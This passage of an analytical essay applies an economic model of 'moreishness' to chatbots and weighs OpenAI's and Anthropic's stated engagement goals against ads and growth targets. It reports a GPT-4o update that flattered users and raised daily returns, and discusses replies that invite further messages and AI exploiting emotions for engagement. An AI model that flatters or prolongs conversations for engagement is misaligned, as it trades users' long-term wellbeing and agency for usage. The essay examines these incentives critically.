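Visits get 50% longer while their value to the user falls from 5 to 0, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, whatever the numbers, if only moreishness changes, use peaks at the point where the user gains nothing from it.

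The platform can't distinguish this from an improvement by measuring the length of visits. If it found content that held system 2's interest for 15 items instead of 10 and had no pull on system 1, visits would also last 15 items, but each visit would be worth 7.5.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose $\bar v$ rises by 0.4 times $p$. The user then does best when $p$ is 0.5, with visits of 11 items worth 6. A platform that maximised length would extend visits to nearly 19 items, where the value is again zero.

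The model describes feeds, but it could also apply to a chatbot's replies, with each reply treated as an item. After writing a tenant's letter to the landlord, for example, a chatbot might offer to write a firmer one or remark on how unfair the landlord has been. Some of the Reddit users saw closing lines such as "Would you like me to..." as an attempt to increase engagement. But they couldn't know why the chatbot wrote those lines, and the tenant may need a firmer letter.

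This is a theory, and the researchers don't estimate how many real users are in this position. They treat all items as coming from the same distribution and leave out the effect past use can have on later cravings, which formal models of addiction include. They also assume that people's deliberate preferences are their real ones, which someone who enjoys an idle evening might dispute.

### Why leaving is a weak correction

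In the example, the platform can take away 80% of what a visit was worth without losing the user, because the user stays as long as a visit is better than nothing. This is true even though users in the model correctly estimate what visits are worth to them. A rival would strengthen the threat of leaving, since users could switch as soon as they found something better. But they would have to recognise that it was better, which the shoppers in Liang's experiment couldn't do at first.

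Users may also take a long time to leave, as Facebook found with clickbait, and their leaving can make the remaining figures look better. Suppose 70 of a chatbot's 100 users rate it 8 out of 10 and 30 rate it 3, for an average of 6.5. If 20 of those who rated it 3 leave, the average rises to about 7.4, although the chatbot hasn't improved.

The people a chatbot harms most may have the hardest time giving it up. Noshin and colleagues estimate, from a rough count based on word lists, that 1.4% of the discussion they studied concerned addiction. Some users said they had come to depend on ChatGPT's validation, and thought isolated people and those with mental health problems were most at risk. But others who were lonely or dealing with trauma deliberately sought affirmation and valued it, so a developer can't assume that all of them would be better off without it.

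Other users stayed and told the chatbot to be more critical, for example by asking it to play a particular character. This may solve the problem for them, but a developer that counts return visits will record their visits as a success.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for

If users have only limited influence, a lot depends on what developers choose to aim for. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

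OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is partly right, because in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, nobody returns to something that makes them worse off overall. But the user in the example keeps returning as the value of a visit falls from 5 to almost nothing. People had also been more likely to return daily to the version of GPT-4o that flattered them.

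In August 2025, six months before it began testing ads, the company argued that its goals matched its users' because people who get real help will want to subscribe "for the long haul". A subscriber who gets a good answer in one message pays as much as one who needs ten, and costs less to serve. With ads, the person who needs ten messages may be worth more to the company, because each reply is another chance to show an ad.

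In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI forbade them to pursue revenue or extra sales for the company. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published by OpenAI, explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

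Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might feel after learning more or thinking for longer, for instance about whether to send an angry email. But the model should only raise the point and leave the decision to the user, because a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants would also undermine human agency. This partly answers the objection that people's considered judgments aren't always right, since the user can reconsider and still makes the choice.

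The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also covers memory. The model should answer fully and accurately when a user asks how it used earlier conversations, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German site KIberblick. This could help people notice when a chatbot agrees with them because of what it remembers about them, if the model can describe its own behaviour correctly.

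OpenAI acknowledges that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) gives the flattering GPT-4o update as an example of this gap. Even if a model followed the rule against seeking revenue in every one of its conversations, its developer might still have released it because more people came back in an A/B test.

OpenAI's ad design has a similar limit. Ads appear below the answer with the advertiser's name and logo, which makes the two harder to confuse, and OpenAI aims to keep ads out of sensitive conversations. Separating ads from answers protects users from answers written to sell a product, but not from answers written to prolong the conversation. An answer that no advertiser influenced could still lead the user to send another message and see another ad.

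Anthropic sets out its policy in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which it uses in training its Claude models. The company warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the "real positive value" they get and not out of compulsion. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources.

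This standard depends on why people come back, which Anthropic can't learn by counting return visits. To check whether Claude meets it, Anthropic would need other evidence, such as follow-up surveys or experiments in which some people stop using Claude for a while. Kleinberg and colleagues cite similar experiments on social media, in which people who stopped using it didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier.

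### Whether ads and growth targets pull the other way

Critics of online platforms usually say, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, that the platforms pursue revenue at their users' expense. Anthropic has raised a similar concern that AI systems might exploit users' emotions to increase engagement or revenue, because of either their training or "the business incentives of their creators". The usual criticism and the model by Kleinberg and colleagues imply different remedies. Charging users directly should remove much of the problem if ad revenue is the main cause. But if companies mistake use for benefit, as in the model, a subscription service that measures its success by use could make the same mistake.

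Evidence from inside companies suggests that growth targets drive the pursuit of engagement at least as much as ads do. OpenAI set its target for daily users in October 2025, when ChatGPT had no ads. Facebook, which did have ads, was unwilling to lose many interactions to reduce false material. These cases show that companies weigh engagement heavily, but they don't show how the companies would have behaved without advertising.

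The best counterexample is Google's decision to show fewer ads on its mobile search pages. But showing too many would in time have reduced clicks, and Google's experiments ran long enough to detect this. An ad-funded company therefore has a reason to protect its users from harms that eventually reduce its revenue, but flattery that makes people return more often might never reduce it.

To test whether advertising changes ChatGPT's answers, researchers could track how often successive versions flatter users or end with an offer to continue, starting before February 2026, and compare the trend with that of chatbots that carry no ads. Comparing answers on ChatGPT plans with and without ads could miss the effect, because OpenAI could train one model for both, and any effect of advertising would then reach subscribers too.
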